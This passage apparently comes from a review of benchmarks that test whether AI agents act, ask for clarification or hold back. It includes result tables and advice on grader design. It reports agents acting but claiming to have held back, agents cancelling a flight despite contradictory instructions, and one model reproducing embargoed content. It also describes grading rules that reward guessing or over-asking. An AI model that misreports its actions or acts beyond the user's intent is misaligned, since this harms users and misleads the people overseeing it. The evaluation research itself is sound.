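About half of the pairs contain requests to change something, and the rest contain only requests for information. When the agent should hold back, it passes only if it explicitly refuses or asks for clarification and has not called any tool that makes the change. A language model judges the agent's final reply, and software checks the tool calls. For information requests, the result depends only on the reply.

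The researchers ran 17 models once on each task: six GPT models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, three Claude models, two Gemini models and six open-weight models. These are some of the results.

| Model | Passed when it should act | Passed when it should hold back | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
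| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly the same paired score but made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting.

The table also shows why testing agents on a realistic mix of requests isn't enough. If 95% of requests were complete, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash would both handle about 89% of all requests correctly. But Gemini 3 Flash would fail on more than half of the requests where it should have held back, compared with about a third for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

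Failing to hold back properly doesn't always mean acting. Across all models, the runs in which the agent should have held back ended like this:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and raised the problem | 59.9% |
| Went ahead without raising it | 19.7% |
| Took no critical action, but didn't raise the problem either | 17.8% |
| Acted, but claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

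Agents therefore wrongly went ahead in at least 22.3% of these runs. The last group is small but worrying. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

It is harder to determine how often agents wrongly hold back. Agents failed 19.4% of the complete tasks on average, but in some of those failures the agent attempted the task and left out a required step. The pass rate was 9.8 points lower on tasks that involved a change than on tasks that asked for information, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of carrying out several steps. Agents therefore probably hold back wrongly on well under 19.4% of complete tasks.

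Agents were also no more careful when a mistake would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of the tasks that asked only for information.

### Requests with a missing detail

Thirty-nine of the pairs test how the agent handles a missing detail. In one pair, the user asks the agent to find the boarding pass for booking STN-48291 and save the attached ticket. The other version of the request leaves out the booking code, and the inbox contains several emails that could be the right one.

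On average, models got both halves right in about 51% of these pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 69.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 60.5%. Gemini 3 Flash came last with 34.2%. It passed roughly nine in ten of the complete requests, but when it did, it held back on the incomplete version only 37% of the time. There were few pairs and each was run once, so a single pair changes a model's score by more than two percentage points, and small differences between models mean little.

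Even these scores don't show how often agents choose the wrong target. On a complete request, the software checks that the agent called the right tools but ignores the arguments. An agent that saved the ticket for a different booking could pass if its final reply sounded like a completed task. Nobody answers the agent's questions, so a vague "Can you tell me more?" can earn the same credit as a question that lists the bookings in the inbox.

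### Looking before asking

CAR-bench, which Kirmayr and colleagues built around an in-car assistant, also tests whether the agent tries to find the answer on its own. Of its 240 tasks, 50 contain an ambiguity that either the user or the car's records can settle. The agent fails if it acts too soon and reaches the wrong result, or if it asks the user about something it could have looked up.

In an example from CAR-bench's task guide, a driver asks the agent to open the sunroof but doesn't say how far. The driver's saved preference is 50%. The agent checks the weather, warns the driver about the rain and gets permission to continue, but never checks the preference. It opens the sunroof to 100% and fails the task.

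Each agent attempts every task three times. The table shows results for the ambiguous tasks, including those for Claude Opus 4.6, which leads the leaderboard on the CAR-bench website.

| Model | Average run | Passed all three runs | Passed at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 46% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 42% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56% | 38% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 36% | 68% |

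If Claude Opus 4.6 had the same 58% chance of passing every task on every run, it would pass a given task in all three runs about 20% of the time and in at least one run 93% of the time. Its actual results were much more consistent: it passed 23 of the 50 tasks in every run, 16 in none, and 11 in some runs but not others. Running the agent again would help with those 11, but it probably needs better judgment about what to look up to pass the 16 it always failed.

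Kirmayr and colleagues attribute about 90% of GPT-5's failures on ambiguous tasks to acting prematurely. That category seems to include asking the driver before checking the records as well as choosing a wrong value, so the figure doesn't show how often each happened. Reporting the two mistakes separately would help, because they have very different consequences.

These models are older than the Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 models in the reservation tests, which always opened the competing record when the search returned a count. Newer models may well do better on CAR-bench too. But an agent can see from a count that there is something to look for, while nothing in the sunroof request suggests that the user has a saved preference.

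### Noticing a problem without raising it

An agent may have the information it needs to see that a request is ambiguous and still not ask. In the reservation tests, most earlier agents could say how many records matched when asked, but often acted on one anyway. Some AgentAbstain tasks have problems that become visible only after the agent starts work. In 74% of failures on those tasks, the agent continued after receiving a tool result that revealed the problem.

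A direct question such as "How many reservations match?" points the model to the problem, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the agent had already noticed the problem and ignored it. In some runs, however, the agent did mention the problem before continuing. For example, GPT-5.4 repeated a label that marked some material as confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content.

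*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests for the same gap in agents that search the web. Each of its 210 questions fits both a famous answer and a little-known one, and the little-known one is correct. The agent could search, answer, or ask yes-or-no questions of a simulated user who knew the details that distinguish the two. GPT-5 did best of the 17 models, answering 13.7% of the questions correctly, but it answered 67.9% correctly when given those details at the start.

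Having more chances to ask made little difference. When the limit rose from 5 rounds of searching and asking to 20, GPT-5 increased its questions from 1.1 to only 1.9 per task. In a separate experiment, its accuracy rose from 20% to 40% when it had to ask eight questions before answering. So it could often use the answers but rarely asked for them unless required to. Claude Sonnet 4 gained much less from being made to ask.

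Searching may have made the problem worse. GPT-5 scored 25.2% when it could ask but not search, almost twice its score with both options. When a description fits something famous, a search will probably return the famous answer, which could make the agent confident enough to stop. This would fit Xuan and colleagues' finding that search made models more confident in their wrong answers.

The low scores don't show how often agents guess wrongly in ordinary searches, because the questions were designed to make the obvious guess wrong. The researchers also rewrote any question that at least two of three test models could answer without help. Since every question was ambiguous, an agent couldn't lose points for asking unnecessarily. But asking often wasn't enough to do well. GPT-4o mini spent 74% of its rounds asking clarifying questions and GLM-4.5 spent 0.25%, yet both got about 7% right.

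### When a grading rule punishes sound inference

Suppose a grader checks whether the user explicitly stated each argument's value. In the sunroof example, the driver never said "50%", so the grader would mark the correct value as unsupported. It would also reject Alex Chen's address, even when the company has only one Alex.

Such a rule favors agents that ask too much. Suppose the user states the value in 60 of 100 requests, and the records settle it in the other 40. An agent that looks up those 40 values correctly would score 60%. An agent that ignores the records and asks 40 needless questions would score 100%, because the user would then have stated every value. Training a model on those scores would teach it to stop using the records.

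The word-for-word rule in CAST is less strict, but it also rules out some sound inferences. If a grader's instructions allow inference from context but its checklist covers only what the user said, the checklist will probably determine the score.

Looking only at the final value causes a different problem by rewarding lucky guesses. If two records fit equally well and the test designer has marked one as correct, an agent that picks at random will pass half the time. Repeating the test catches some of this guessing, since such an agent would pass three runs in a row only one time in eight. But an agent that always picks the first record will pass every run if the correct record comes first, so the test should also vary the order of the records, as the retail test did.

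A fairer grader would start from what the agent could have known, in three steps:

1. List every value that fits the request, the records, and any documented default.
2. If only one fits, accept it, whoever supplied it, and count a question about it as unnecessary.
3. If several fit, require the agent to ask, or to disclose its choice while the user can still undo it.

The grader should check that the agent looked up the information it needed. In CAR-bench's sunroof example, the agent got full marks for gathering information even though it never looked up the driver's preference. It failed because the sunroof ended up in the wrong position, so an agent that had guessed the correct position, 50%, would apparently have passed.

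CAR-bench handles the order of events better. It penalizes a wrong change even if the agent later corrects it, because an unexpected movement could distract the driver. A check of only the final state would miss an email sent to the wrong Alex before another went to the right one.

Language models can be reliable graders if their task is narrow enough. In AgentAbstain, the model judge only had to decide whether a reply held back, and it disagreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 4 of 200 replies. In all four, the judge decided that the reply held back and most of the reviewers decided that it didn't. Judging whether an inference was justified is harder, because the judge also needs the records.

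### What the simulated user knows

Most tests use a language model to play the user, and changing that model's instructions can affect the results as much as changing the agent. Deng, Huang and colleagues limited their simulated user to "yes", "no" and "I don't know", so that an agent couldn't request all the hidden details at once. They then repeated the test with four models and let the simulated user answer freely.

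| Model | Yes-or-no answers | Free answers | All details given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.7% | 25.7% | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.7% | 17.1% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 11.4% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5% | 7.6% | 59.1% |

GPT-5's score nearly doubled, although it spent a slightly smaller share of its rounds asking questions. It got more information from each answer. Real users' answers are usually closer to those in the second version, since someone asked "Do you mean Alex Chen?" will often reply "No, Kumar."

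A simulated user may also be unable to answer, like most of the shoppers in the altered retail benchmark. The agent should have stopped in those conversations, but scoring only completed tasks would have counted stopping as a failure. A test should therefore include some users who know the missing detail and some who don't, with separate results for each group.

Simulated users also make mistakes. Kirmayr and colleagues inspected every failure in five runs of CAR-bench with GPT-5. On the 50 ambiguous tasks, the simulated user made an error in 7 of 250 conversations, or 2.8%. Those errors alone kept four tasks from passing all five runs, which lowered the share of tasks that did so by 8 percentage points. Requiring success in every run greatly magnifies the effect of rare errors by the simulated user, so researchers need to check the user's side of failed conversations too.

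### The software around the model

The same model can also score very differently in different software. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) moved seven benchmarks into a common harness and kept each benchmark's own definition of success. On tau-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o had originally scored 61.2% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 20.0%. In the common harness, GPT-4o scored 28.7% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 55.7%.

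The harness can also affect whether a model acts. The Berkeley leaderboard tests whether a model calls a tool when a relevant one is available and refrains when none is.

| Model | What the model should do | Original software | Common harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Call a tool | 81.3% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Refrain | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Call a tool | 75.0% | 81.3% |
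| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Refrain | 93.7% | 77.7% |

The change of software had no apparent effect on how often Qwen refrained, so that measure alone would have missed the drop in its tool-calling score. The tool-calling scores are less certain because they all fit a set of only 16 tasks, in which Qwen would have gone from 13 successes to 6. Zhu and colleagues also changed the prompts and the way models called tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause. Still, a developer should test the agent in the software that customers will use, including the software's way of asking the user a question.

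### Which measures to report together

A paired score treats acting too soon and asking too much as equally bad. Suppose agent A asks needlessly on 20% of clear requests and acts without asking on 2% of ambiguous ones, while agent B asks needlessly on 2% of clear requests and acts without asking on 20% of ambiguous ones. Both agents handle 89% of requests correctly on a paired test, and if their mistakes are independent, each gets about 78% of pairs right.

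If each agent then received 1,000 real requests, 20 of them ambiguous, and a guess between two targets were right half the time, Agent A would on average ask about 216 questions and choose a wrong target 0.2 times. Agent B would ask about 36 questions and choose a wrong target twice. The table gives each agent's total loss, counting each question as 1 and using the made-up losses from the cost rule.

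| Loss from a wrong target | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (a draft) | 217 | 46 |
| 100 (an internal email) | 236 | 236 |
| 1,000 (a deletion) | 416 | 2,036 |

Agent B is much better for drafts, much worse for deletions, and equally good for internal emails. A developer can't choose between the agents from the paired score, because the choice requires separate rates for the two mistakes, the harm from acting on each wrong target, and an estimate of how often real requests are ambiguous.

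Five measures would cover most of what a developer needs:

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Wrong-target actions | Actions on a person, file or record the user didn't mean, weighted by the harm |
| Over-asking | Questions about details that the request and the records already settle |
| Completion | Tasks finished on the right target, including those finished after the user answers |
| Leaks | Details of other people that the agent reveals while working out the target |
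| Competing records opened | How often the agent opens the other matching record before it acts |

Several of these measures are misleading on their own. The entity-binding test recorded no wrong-target actions for its gated agents, but those agents held back from acting in more than two-thirds of runs. An agent can score well on completion if the test contains few ambiguous requests. Opening the competing record usually makes an agent more careful, but in the retail test it also showed the agent another customer's details, which it could then repeat.

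The last measure also helps explain failures. If an agent acts on the wrong Alex without opening the other record, the developer should look first at the search tool or how the agent searches. If the agent opens both records and still emails the wrong person without asking, a better search is unlikely to help. Developers can tell the two cases apart from a log of tool calls, so they can also collect this measure from real use, where nobody has recorded the right answer.
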